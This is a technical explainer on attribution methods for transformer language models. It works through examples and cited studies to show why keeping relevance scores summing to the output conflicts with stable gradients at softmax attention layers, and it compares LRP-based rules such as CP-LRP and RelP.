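# Completeness and gradient stability when attributing through softmax layers

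## Attribution, softmax and the two properties at stake

Attribution, in machine learning, means dividing a model's output among the inputs or internal components that produced it. When a language model predicts "Paris" as the next word, an attribution method scores each word of the prompt, or each component of the network, by how much it contributed to that prediction. Developers use the scores to check that a model's decisions do not depend on information that should not affect them, such as an applicant's sex. Researchers use them to find the components that produce a given behaviour.

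Two requirements for attribution methods conflict in transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. The first is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the output. The second is loosely called a stable or robust gradient. It means, roughly, that the numbers a method computes as it works backward through the network neither explode nor lose all information about the model. Both requirements are met automatically in a linear model. The conflict arises at the softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into proportions and is used in every attention head of a standard transformer.

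### Shares that add up

Take a model with three inputs,

$$f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3,$$

and give it the input (3, 1, 4). The output is 6 − 1 + 2 = 7. Each term depends on one input only, so the shares are 6, −1 and 2, and the minus sign means that the second input lowered the output. Linear models owe much of their popularity in the sciences to this transparency, according to *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, a study of how people walk. In any such model, input $i$ contributes its weight times its value, $w_i x_i$.

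Most models are not linear, so a method needs a substitute for the weight. The simplest one is the derivative. Gradient times input multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input:

$$R_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a linear function without a constant term, the derivative is the weight, so the scores are the shares above and sum exactly to the output. For other functions, the derivative gives only the slope at one point, and the scores can sum to more or less than the output. The product $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) equals 6, but each input receives a score of 6, for a total of 12. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive the general case, in which the scores for a product of $N$ inputs sum to $N$ times the output. The total is too low for a function that rises to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the derivative is zero,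 so the input's score is zero even though the output is 1.

Completeness comes in two forms. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, use the plain one, mostly under the name of conservation: the scores must sum to the output itself, $\sum_i R_i = f(x)$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, measure the output against a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, and require

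$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

They suggest a black picture as the baseline for images and an embedding of zeros for text. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a word. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input and meets this second form of the condition.

The two forms differ if the three-input model has a constant term. Adding 1 raises its output to 8, but the shares still total 7, so the plain sum is off by 1. The sum relative to a baseline of zeros still holds, because the model returns 1 there and 8 − 1 = 7. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that most deep networks have some baseline at which the prediction is close to zero, and with such a baseline the two forms nearly agree.

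Requiring the scores to add up gives them a unit. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to their size and sign. A score of 2 then represents two of the output's seven units, rather than just ranking above a score of 1. Completeness also implies a weaker property, sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ too, that feature must receive the entire difference, so it cannot score zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy, still lists completeness among the axioms for this kind of method, along with sensitivity and implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions.

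### Passing relevance backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, imposes the sum at every layer of a network and not only at the end. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for image classifiers. The procedure starts at the output, whose relevance it sets equal to $f(x)$, and distributes that relevance over the units one layer down, then over the units below those, until it reaches the inputs. The total must stay the same throughout:

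$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

Relevance is thus the share of the output that a unit holds during the backward pass. The basic rule splits it in proportion to what each lower unit contributed on the way up. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ik}$ to unit $k$, it receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}.$$

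Summing over $i$ gives back $R_k$, so no relevance disappears. Bach and colleagues add that the rule needs adapting when the divisor is zero.

They also acknowledge that the conservation equation does not determine a unique answer or guarantee a sensible one. Their counterexample distributes the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. In the three-input model this gives about 4.67, 0.78 and 1.56, again a total of 7, but the second input gets a positive score although it lowered the output. LRP is therefore a family of rules, and choosing among them requires a criterion other than the sum. The scores can also depend on how a network arranges its computation in layers. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* credits Sundararajan and colleagues with showing that LRP lacks implementation invariance.

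Gradient times input belongs to this family too. Ali and colleagues show it by writing the chain rule in terms of relevance. If some component of the network turns $x$ into $y$, then

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{x_i}{y_j}\right) R(y_j).$$

The expression in brackets is a propagation factor, which sets how much of the relevance of output $j$ goes to input $i$. This form lets one check each component of a network by comparing the total relevance that goes in with the total that comes out. Ali and colleagues did this for the transformer and found two components where the totals differ greatly: layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, and the attention head.

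### The softmax inside an attention head

The softmax takes a list of numbers $z_1, \dots, z_N$ and returns

$$s_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one. For example, the inputs (2, 1, 0) become roughly (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Since all outputs share a divisor, raising one input raises its own output and lowers all the others. If all $N$ inputs are equal, each output is $1/N$, even when every input is zero.

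A language model uses the softmax inside its attention heads and again at the end, where it turns the logits, which are unnormalised scores for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), into probabilities. Attribution work usually leaves out this final softmax. Bach and colleagues started from the layer before it in their experiments on handwritten digits, and Achtibat and colleagues attribute logits. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) also attributes logits. Its method, LTP, takes the direction in the network's internal space that raises the logit of a chosen token and passes it backward. In a language model, leaving out the final softmax means that only those in the attention heads remain.

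An attention head moves information from one position in a text to another. It multiplies each token's embedding by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at position $i$, it goes through three steps:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(z_{ij}), \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

First it takes the product of the query at position $i$ with the key of every token $j$ available to it, and scales the result by the square root of the key's length $d_k$. These are the attention scores. The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. (Usage varies: Jantsch and colleagues also write "attention scores" for what comes out of the softmax.)

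Suppose three tokens have scores (2, 1, 0), and their values are the single numbers 1, 4 and −2 instead of vectors. The output is 0.665 + 0.979 − 0.180 = 1.464. If the second token's value rises from 4 to 5, the output rises by 0.245, which is that token's attention weight. If instead its value stays at 4 and its key changes so that its score goes from 1 to 2, the weights become (0.468, 0.468, 0.063) and the output rises to about 2.21. Part of that change comes from the first and third tokens, whose weights fell although their own scores and values stayed the same.

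A token can therefore influence a head through the values, which determine what the head copies, and through the queries and keys, which determine where it copies from. Jantsch and colleagues call these the content and control pathways. For fixed attention weights, the value pathway is linear, and the three terms of the sum above are its exact contributions. Only the pathway through queries and keys crosses the softmax, so a method that attributes through it must divide a softmax output among the attention scores.

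### What a stable gradient can mean

The phrase covers at least three things, and a method may achieve one without the others.

In its most basic sense, stability means that propagation factors stay bounded. Consider a unit with incoming contributions of 5.00 and −4.99, hence an activation of 0.01, and a relevance of 1. The proportional rule assigns 500 to one input and −499 to the other. These scores add up to 1, as conservation requires, but they are useless. If each contribution falls by 0.01, the activation becomes −0.01 and both scores change sign. The usual remedy is to add a tiny constant to the divisor, which loses a negligible amount of relevance. This does not help when a unit with an activation of exactly zero receives relevance, because the tiny constant is then the whole divisor. Achtibat and colleagues saw this happen at the softmax when they compared four propagation rules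 on a question about a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest. Two rules kept all relevances between −4 and 4. The other two, which force the full relevance of the softmax outputs onto the attention scores, gave positive and negative values as large as 10^15 in magnitude, and their heatmaps looked like random noise.

A gradient can also fail by vanishing when the softmax saturates. Scores of (10, 0, 0) give the first token a weight of 0.9999, and every derivative of the softmax is then close to zero; the derivative of the first weight with respect to its own score is about 0.00009. A method that multiplies by derivatives will therefore assign the first score almost no relevance, even though setting it to 0 would cut the weight to a third. The factors are bounded, so this failure is separate from exploding gradients. Achtibat and colleagues point out that inside an attention head some relevance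 still flows through the values, but at a standalone softmax the flow may stop altogether. This is one reason to attribute logits rather than probabilities.

The remaining sense compares the explanations of two nearby inputs, which should differ only a little. Completeness and bounded factors together do not guarantee this. For example, if a function returns the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$, gradient times input gives the whole output to the larger input. The attributions sum exactly to the output, and no derivative exceeds 1. But at (1.00, 0.99) all the credit goes to $x_1$, and at (0.99, 1.00) all of it goes to $x_2$.

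Jantsch and colleagues use "robust" to mean bounded when they write that LTP breaks completeness "for the sake of a robust gradient". When choosing their softmax rule, they explain that naively replacing the softmax with a linear function would be unstable, because each softmax output depends on all the scores and stays above zero even when the scores are zero. They call the rule they adopt instead stable but non-conservative. Their sensitivity analysis varies LTP's weighting parameters, which balance the routes through the network, but does not measure how explanations change under small edits to the input.

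### Testing whether scores are faithful

A correct total and bounded factors are properties of the arithmetic used to compute the scores. Faithfulness is a separate property that concerns whether the scores describe the model accurately, and researchers test it by intervening on the model and observing the output.

The most common test removes the tokens with the highest scores. In the version Jantsch and colleagues call disruption, they replace the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and record the probability of the correct next token, which should fall sharply if the ranking is good. In recovery, they keep only the top-ranked tokens and zero the rest, and the probability should stay high. Their overall score is the gap between the two. In a related test, Achtibat and colleagues remove tokens once from most to least relevant and once from least to most relevant, and measure the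 area between the two curves. A random ranking serves as the baseline, which varies by task. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random rankings had a gap of 8.56 on short factual completions and 1.49 on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words.

These tests have known defects. A sentence with words removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's output can change for reasons unrelated to the missing words. The result also depends on what the tester puts in their place. The tests don't measure completeness either, because they use only the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten would make the sum badly wrong but leave the removal curves unchanged.

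Leave-one-out removes each token in turn, records the change in the output, and restores the token before removing the next. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) uses these changes as the reference for evaluating LRP scores by correlation. The changes need not sum to the output. For the product of 2 and 3, setting either factor to zero lowers the output from 6 to 0, so the two changes total 12. If two words carry the same information and either would be enough, removing one of them may leave the output unchanged, in which case both changes are zero.

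Activation patching is the standard for internal components. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, say about the capital of France, and on another about the capital of Italy, then repeats the first run with a single activation copied in from the second. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carried the difference. Patching captures both a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers. The copied activation is also one that the model really produces, whereas a vector of zeros may not be. But patching requires a separate run for every component. Jantsch and colleagues timed it against LTP on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the long passages of SQuAD v2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. Patching took 5,371 seconds, while LTP's single forward and backward pass took 129.

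## Why the sum and the stable gradient conflict at a softmax

A method that attributes through queries and keys has to divide each attention weight among the attention scores. If it replaces the softmax with its tangent at the observed scores and reads off the shares as in a linear model, the shares do not add up to the weight. The usual corrections either introduce a divisor that can reach zero or give credit to scores that had no effect. The derivatives of the softmax and a few small examples, calculated from made-up inputs, show why.

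### What the derivatives leave over

Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the inputs of a softmax, which in an attention head are the attention scores, and let $s_1, \dots, s_N$ be its outputs, the attention weights. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i} = \begin{cases} s_j(1-s_j) & \text{if } i=j,\\ -s_j s_i & \text{if } i\neq j. \end{cases}$$

The softmax Jacobian collects these derivatives in a matrix, $\mathrm{diag}(s) - ss^\top$. At scores (2, 1, 0), where the weights are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), it is

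$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.223 & -0.163 & -0.060\\ -0.163 & 0.185 & -0.022\\ -0.060 & -0.022 & 0.082 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the first weight, gradient times input gives contributions of 0.4454, −0.1628 and 0, which sum to 0.283. The weight is 0.665, so the contributions account for less than half of it.

The same calculation for any output $j$ gives

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i}\,x_i = s_j(x_j - m), \qquad m = \sum_i s_i x_i.$$

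Here $m$ is the mean of the scores, weighted by the attention weights themselves; in the example it is 1.575. The rest of the output is the bias term, the part that the tangent assigns to no input:

$$b_j = s_j - s_j(x_j - m) = s_j(1 - x_j + m).$$

For the first weight it is 0.383.

No choice of scores closes this gap for all the weights at once. The weights always add up to one, so changing the scores cannot alter their total, and their linear parts must add up to zero. The bias terms therefore add up to one, which is the entire total to be explained. At scores (2, 1, 0), for example, the linear parts are 0.283, −0.141 and −0.142.

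Using the derivatives is much more stable. The propagation factor from output $j$ to input $i$ is the derivative multiplied by $x_i/s_j$, which simplifies to $x_i(1-s_i)$ when $i=j$ and to $-x_i s_i$ otherwise. Because $s_j$ cancels, a tiny attention weight cannot make the factor explode. The factor is also never larger in magnitude than the score $x_i$. For the sum to be exact, each output's factors would have to total 1, but they total $x_j - m$, which is 0.425 for the first weight.

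Ordinary layers can leave a remainder too, but there it belongs to identifiable parameters. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, a study of image transformers, call a function FullGrad-complete if

$$f(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,x + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i}\,b_i,$$

with each $b_i$ a constant that the network learned. They prove that this holds for any function that is affine (linear plus a constant) in the neighbourhood of the observed input, and that sums and compositions of such functions keep the property. Their result covers classical image networks, whose activation functions consist of straight pieces, everywhere except at the joints between pieces. It does not cover attention. A softmax has no learned constant that could take the remainder. Its "bias" is whatever the tangent misses, and it changes with every input.

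Mehri and colleagues also prove that the attributions for a quotient of two FullGrad-complete functions sum to exactly zero. For example, the quotient $x_1/x_2$ equals 2 at (6, 3), but gradient times input gives scores of 2 and −2. The softmax is also a quotient, and although the proof doesn't cover it because of its exponentials, the linear parts of its outputs cancel in a similar way when added together.

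### What the bias consists of

The bias is the value that the tangent at the observed scores reaches when extended to the point where all scores are zero. The softmax itself equals $1/N$ there, because equal scores give equal weights. The bias is therefore the sum of this default $1/N$ and a curvature error, which is the difference between the tangent and the softmax at zero.

| Attention scores | Weight of the first token | Linear part | Bias | Default $1/N$ | Curvature error |
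|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 0.283 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.049 |
| (10, 1, 0) | 0.9998 | 0.0016 | 0.998 | 0.333 | 0.665 |
| 6.91, then 1,000 zeros | 0.500 | 1.727 | −1.227 | 0.001 | −1.228 |

At (2, 1, 0), the default makes up most of the bias, and the tangent is a fair approximation. At (10, 1, 0), the softmax is saturated, so the linear part is almost zero. Nearly the whole weight is bias, and two thirds of that bias is curvature error.

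The last row represents a long text in which one token receives half the attention. Here the linear part is more than three times the weight, so the bias is negative. The tangent, extended back to zero, gives an attention weight of −1.227, which is impossible. The scores then sum to too much instead of too little.

The two parts of the bias need different treatment. The default is a real property of the softmax, because a head that scores all tokens equally still distributes its attention. Achtibat and colleagues liken the default to a virtual bias term, which is why their rule lets a bias absorb relevance. The curvature error comes from approximating a curved function with a straight line. Assigning the entire bias to the default is roughly right for three tokens with moderate scores, but not for a saturated head or the long text in the table.

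### Three ways to force the sum

The simplest repair attributes each weight entirely to its own score. It treats the softmax as multiplying each score $x_j$ by a slope of $s_j/x_j$, which gives exactly the weight $s_j$. Jantsch and colleagues use this ratio rule for the SiLU, another function in the network, which takes $x$ to $x/(1+e^{-x})$. The rule is safe there because the slope is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which always lies between 0 and 1 and equals one half when $x$ is zero.

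The rule works for the SiLU because the function is zero at zero, so the numerator shrinks along with the divisor. A softmax output does not shrink to zero as its score approaches zero. The rule gives an attention weight of 0.2 a slope of 20 if its score is 0.01 and a slope of −20 if its score is −0.01, even though such a small change in the score hardly affects the weight.

A score near zero has no special meaning in a softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores. The scores (2, 1, 0) and (0.01, −0.99, −1.99) therefore produce identical weights, but the ratio rule gives the first score a slope of 0.33 in the first case and 66.5 in the second. The rule also ignores every interaction between scores, so the second and third scores get no share of the first weight, although raising either of them would lower that weight.

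The ratio rule gives each score the relevance of its own weight, which LRP researchers call the identity rule. The large slopes return one step further down, where the method divides a score's relevance among the query-key products that make it up. If those products nearly cancel, the score is close to zero, and the proportional rule gives them huge shares of opposite sign, as in the earlier example of 5.00 and −4.99. In their appendix on numerical stability, Achtibat and colleagues trace the problem to this delay, since the explosion appears only in the layer below the softmax and not at the softmax step itself. The explosion can occur wherever a zero input produces a non-zero output and the rule still assigns relevance to that input.

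A different repair drops the bias and rescales the remaining contributions to sum to the weight. The multiplier is the weight divided by its linear part, which is $1/(x_j - m)$. The divisor is zero whenever the score $x_j$ equals the weighted mean $m$. With scores (1, $a$, 0), this happens for the second weight when $a = e/(e+1)$, or about 0.731, which is an ordinary score.

| | $a = 0.72$ | $a = 0.74$ |
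|---|---|---|
| Second attention weight | 0.356 | 0.360 |
| Multiplier | about −140 | about 175 |
| Share of the first score | 23.5 | −29.5 |
| Share of the second score | −23.2 | 29.8 |

Each pair of shares adds up to the weight, as completeness requires. But changing one score by 0.02 reverses the signs of both shares, and the shares are more than 60 times as large as the weight.

Rescaling also goes wrong when the divisor is far from zero. Unless all scores are equal, some lie below the mean, and the multiplier for their weights is negative. At (2, 1, 0), the first two scores contribute −0.326 and 0.185 to the second weight. The first contribution is correctly negative, because raising the first score reduces attention to the second token. Rescaling multiplies these contributions by −1.74, giving 0.566 and −0.321, so the first score is credited with more than twice the second weight even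 though it lowers that weight. Achtibat and colleagues warn of such sign flips when a rule omits the bias.

Sharing the bias equally avoids this divisor. Each score keeps its own contribution and receives $b_j/N$ on top:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \left(\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i}\,x_i + \frac{b_j}{N}\right)\frac{R_j}{s_j}.$$

For the first weight at (2, 1, 0), the shares are 0.573, −0.035 and 0.128. They add up to the correct total, and none is large. At (10, 1, 0), however, the bias makes up almost the whole weight, so each score receives about 0.333, even though their effects on the weight differ greatly. Setting the first score to zero would remove most of the weight, setting the second to zero would change it by less than 0.0001, and the third is already zero.

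Equal sharing also moves the division by zero to the layer below, so the explosion returns there. That third score is zero but has received relevance, so the next application of the proportional rule divides by zero, or by the tiny constant that replaces it.

Achtibat and colleagues single out two softmax rules, the identity rule and equal sharing, that can cause severe instability. These two produced relevances of up to 10^15 in their comparison on the Mount Everest question. The comparison did not include dropping the bias, so the evidence against that repair is algebraic, not experimental.

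### How early methods handled attention

Most early attempts to use LRP on models with attention aimed to preserve the sum. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) applied it to a Chinese-English translation system, which was a recurrent network with attention rather than a transformer. They divided relevance by weight ratios, where each ratio is an input's term divided by the sum of all the terms. The only constraint they stated on the relevance of the surrounding words to a network unit was that it should sum to the unit's value.

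Ding and colleagues ignored non-linear activation functions because Bach and colleagues had described LRP as unaffected by them. That is reasonable for a function with one input and one output, since all the output's relevance goes to that input. But a softmax has many inputs, each of which affects every output. Ding and colleagues gave ratios for matrix products, element-wise products and maxima, but did not discuss the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues assume that Ding's group passed relevance through it unchanged, which would be the identity rule.

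The ratio rule for element-wise products has a similar weakness. It gives each factor a share of the output equal to that factor divided by the sum of the factors. If the factors are 2 and −2, the output is −4 but the sum is zero, so the shares are undefined.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, extended LRP to a transformer and gave an explicit formula for the softmax. They used the fixed sum to measure what proportion of each prediction came from the source sentence and what proportion came from the words the model had already produced. The two contributions add up to 1 at every step, so they could show, for instance, that the source contributes less as the translation gets longer.

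Their formula starts from a point where all inputs are zero and shares the function's value there equally:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}f_j(0) + \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\,x_i.$$

For a softmax, $f_j(0)$ is the default $1/N$. The method then discards the negative terms and scales the positive ones to the required total. For the first weight at the input (2, 1, 0), the terms are 0.557, −0.052 and 0.111, and the final shares are about 0.555, 0 and 0.111. The initial terms leave out the curvature error of 0.049, and the scaling makes up for it.

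Achtibat and colleagues classify Voita and colleagues' method as sharing the bias equally and call it unstable. The description is not quite accurate, because the method shares only the default. The verdict of instability also depends on the rule used in the next layer down. Achtibat and colleagues derive the explosion by assuming the ordinary proportional rule, which divides by the net sum of positive and negative terms. Voita and colleagues used their positive-only rule throughout, which divides by the sum of the positive terms alone. If a score of zero is the sum of 2 and −2, their divisor is 2. It can be zero only if no term is positive.

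The instability therefore comes from combining equal sharing with the ordinary rule, so the argument does not apply to the complete method of 2020. The way that method bounds its shares prevents it from representing evidence against a prediction. Voita and colleagues had tried giving positive and negative terms the same importance, but the resulting patterns did not look reasonable to them on visual inspection.

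In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) found the same conflict at skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the two numbers being added are 22,026 and −22,025, their sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into shares of 22,026 and −22,025. They used an example of this form to show that scores can grow very large while their sum stays constant.

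Their remedy rescales the relevance of the two added parts so that the total is correct and each part's total lies between zero and the whole. This bounds the totals but not the individual scores. Suppose one part contains 1,000 and −999, the other contains −999 and 1,000, and each of the two elementwise sums has a relevance of 1. Each part then has a total relevance of 1 out of 2, which is already within range, so the rescaling changes nothing and the individual scores stay at about a thousand in magnitude.

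Achtibat and colleagues list the method of Chefer and colleagues under the identity rule for the softmax. But the general propagation formula in Chefer and colleagues' 2020 paper uses the derivative-based factors from the beginning of this derivation, so at a softmax it would pass on $x_j - m$ for each unit of relevance instead of 1.

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) left Voita's and Chefer's methods out of their comparison, citing the instability that Achtibat and colleagues had reported. They also objected that neither method's own rules conserve relevance inside the attention layer, and that both methods restore the total artificially by normalising afterwards. On that view, a correct final sum is little evidence that a method conserves relevance, because one can rescale any set of scores with a non-zero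 total to reach that sum.

### How general the conflict is

The failure of three repairs does not prove that every possible rule fails. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves an impossibility result for a different class of functions, piecewise-linear ones, which follow one linear formula, with its own weights and constant, in each region of the input space. It shows that a saliency map (a set of attribution scores) cannot in general be complete and also depend, within each region, only on that region's weights and constant. Functions with different weights and constants can share a map, which then cannot give the right sum for all of them. The conflict disappears in networks without constants. The theorem does not apply to the softmax, which is not piecewise linear, but there too the difficulty comes from a constant that belongs to no input.

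For the softmax itself, a short argument covers part of the ground. Suppose a rule writes every attention weight as a sum of coefficients times scores,

$$s_j = \sum_i A_{ji}\,x_i,$$

with no bias, where the coefficients may depend on the scores in any way. If all the scores are close to zero, the left side is close to $1/N$, and the right side can match it only if some coefficient is large. With three scores of 0.01, at least one coefficient must be 11 or more, and with three scores of 0.001, at least 111. If all scores are exactly zero, no coefficients work. Every rule of this form therefore becomes unbounded near that point, whichever way it divides the credit.

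Away from the point where all scores are zero, exact sums and bounded coefficients are compatible. For example, a rule could divide each weight among the scores in proportion to their squares. At (2, 1, 0), the first score would get four fifths of every weight, the second score one fifth, and the third nothing. The sums are exact, a score of zero receives no relevance, and the coefficients stay moderate unless all scores are near zero. But the rule ignores the Jacobian, so it gives the first score four fifths of the credit for the third weight, even though raising the first score lowers that weight. Tests of the sum and of the size of the coefficients would not detect this error. A rule must also reflect how the softmax responds to its inputs, which is harder to state as an axiom.

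The obstacle at zero disappears if the relevance must sum to $s_j - 1/N$, the output's change from a baseline of equal scores, rather than to $s_j$. This difference shrinks to zero along with the scores, so the coefficients can stay bounded. The argument also doesn't apply to methods that send no relevance through the softmax.

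## First position: keep the sum by holding attention weights fixed

The simplest way around the problem is to send no relevance through the softmax. The method treats the attention weights the model computed for the input as constants and divides the head's output among the values alone. Ali and colleagues proposed this for transformers in 2022, and their version of LRP is called CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

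They preserve the sum because an explanation combines relevance from many heads and layers. If each component adds or loses a different amount during the backward pass, the input scores reflect those errors as well as the model's computation. Researchers also use the sum directly. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds graphs of a model's internal features and keeps only those that together explain 80% of the effect on the final logit. This cut-off means little unless the scores add up to that effect.

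### How a head creates and destroys relevance

Ali and colleagues calculated how far gradient times input misses the sum in an attention head. Their head reads two sequences: tokens $x_i$, which supply the keys and values, and tokens $x'_j$, which supply the queries. In self-attention these are the same tokens, and each one collects relevance in both roles. With scores $q_{ij}$ and attention weights $p_{ij}$, the output at position $j$ is $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}x_i$. (They treat the value matrix as a separate linear layer that comes afterwards.) Their Proposition 3.1 states that

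$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j},x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

The last term is the error, which contains the attention-weighted covariance between scores and tokens. The covariance appears twice because each score is a product of a query and a key, and gradient times input credits both. The proposition assumes that the scores and tokens have a weighted mean of zero, but the result does not depend on this, because each of the two extra terms in the appendix's general equation equals the same covariance without that assumption.

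Suppose a head's two tokens are the numbers 2 and 1, the query token is 1, and each score is the token times the query. The scores are (2, 1), the weights are (0.731, 0.269), and the output is 1.731. Gradient times input gives 1.855 and 0.072 to the two tokens and 0.197 to the query token, for a total of 2.124. The excess of 0.393 is twice the covariance. In a second head, where the query token is −1, the smaller token gets more weight, the covariance is negative, and the total is 0.876 for an output of 1.269. The first head's output is about 1.4 times the second's, but it receives 2.4 times the relevance. Ali and colleagues warn that some heads may be over- or underrepresented in the explanation in this way.

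Layer normalisation has a worse defect. It subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation, and Ali and colleagues show that gradient times input then gives

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The factor in brackets is almost zero, so nearly all the relevance disappears. For example, the inputs (3, 1) become (1, −1), and so do (6, 2). Since scaling the inputs up or down changes nothing, the derivatives multiplied by the inputs sum to about zero, even though the first output is 1.

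### Fixing the weights and the divisor

Ali and colleagues' remedy treats two quantities as constants: the attention weights in every head and the divisor in every normalisation layer. The first gives their rule for attention heads,

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j).$$

With fixed weights, the output of the two-token head is $0.731x_1 + 0.269x_2$. The shares are 1.462 and 0.269, which add up to 1.731, and the calculation uses no derivative of the softmax. Similarly, holding the divisor fixed at 1 in the normalisation example makes the first output $(x_1 - x_2)/2$, so the inputs 3 and 1 receive 1.5 and −0.5.

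With attention weights held fixed, the derivative of a head's output with respect to a token is that token's attention weight, which lies between 0 and 1. Saturation does no harm, because a head that puts 0.9999 of its weight on one token passes nearly all the relevance to that token. The rule as written has a divisor that can approach zero, but Arras and colleagues prove that gradient times input, applied to the modified network, produces the same scores without division. In practice, a programmer marks the weights and divisors as constants and runs the ordinary backward pass. This doesn't change the model's prediction, and it takes less time than plain gradient times input. Ali and colleagues measured averages of 0.012 and 0.017 seconds per film-review sentence, respectively.

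The idea came from LSTMs, recurrent networks in which gates multiply a signal to control how much of it passes. Arras and colleagues equate Ali and colleagues' treatment with an LSTM rule called signal-take-all, which gives all the relevance of such a product to the signal and none to the gate. In an attention head, the attention weight is the gate and the value is the signal. Ali and colleagues support using this rule in transformers by citing its theoretical justification and good results in LSTMs.

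### What the 2022 experiments found

Ali and colleagues first checked the sum on two trained transformers, one for the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and one for handwritten digits. With both quantities fixed, the total relevance followed the output closely. They put the small remaining deviations down to the learned constants in linear layers. On the digits, plain gradient times input gave a total that was almost anticorrelated with the output.

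They then tested faithfulness on nine datasets of reviews, tweets, dialogue, digits and molecules. In the activation test, they started from an empty input, added the most relevant parts first, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. In the pruning test, they removed the least relevant parts first and measured how far the logits moved. The averages in the table are calculated from their nine results.

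| Method | Activation, SST-2 (higher is better) | Activation, average of nine datasets | Pruning error, SST-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.535 | 3.97 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.728 | 2.10 |
| Fixed attention weights only | 0.855 | 0.737 | 2.02 |
| Fixed normalisation only | 0.907 | 0.777 | 1.78 |
| Both fixed | 0.908 | 0.783 | 1.56 |

Fixing both the attention weights and the normalisation divisor beat every other method, including several based on raw attention weights, on all nine datasets in both tests. This was a strong result in 2022, but most of the improvement came from the normalisation layers. On average, fixing the divisor alone accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement in the activation test. Fixing only the attention weights did slightly worse than plain gradient times input on two datasets in the activation test and on three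 in the pruning test. Fixing the attention weights as well as the divisor always helped, but usually only slightly. The models were BERT-type text classifiers and two-layer graph transformers, which are small by current standards, and none of them generates text.

### RelP and the search for circuits

Researchers have since moved the approach from input words to internal components, where they look for circuits, the small parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. Activation patching is too slow to test every component of a large model. Attribution patching estimates its result from a gradient. It multiplies the change in a component's activation $n$ between two prompts by the derivative of the output measure $L$, so the estimate is

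$$(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}.$$

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the derivative with the coefficient that LRP's rules produce. It still needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

They tested it on sentences such as "After Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Anna". They paired each sentence with a second one that swaps the two roles. For 100 pairs, they compared the estimates from attribution patching and RelP with true activation patching in eight models. The table gives the correlations for four of these models, with attribution patching before the arrow and RelP after it. The residual stream is the running sum of all component outputs, and the MLPs are the blocks between attention layers that process each position separately.

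| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
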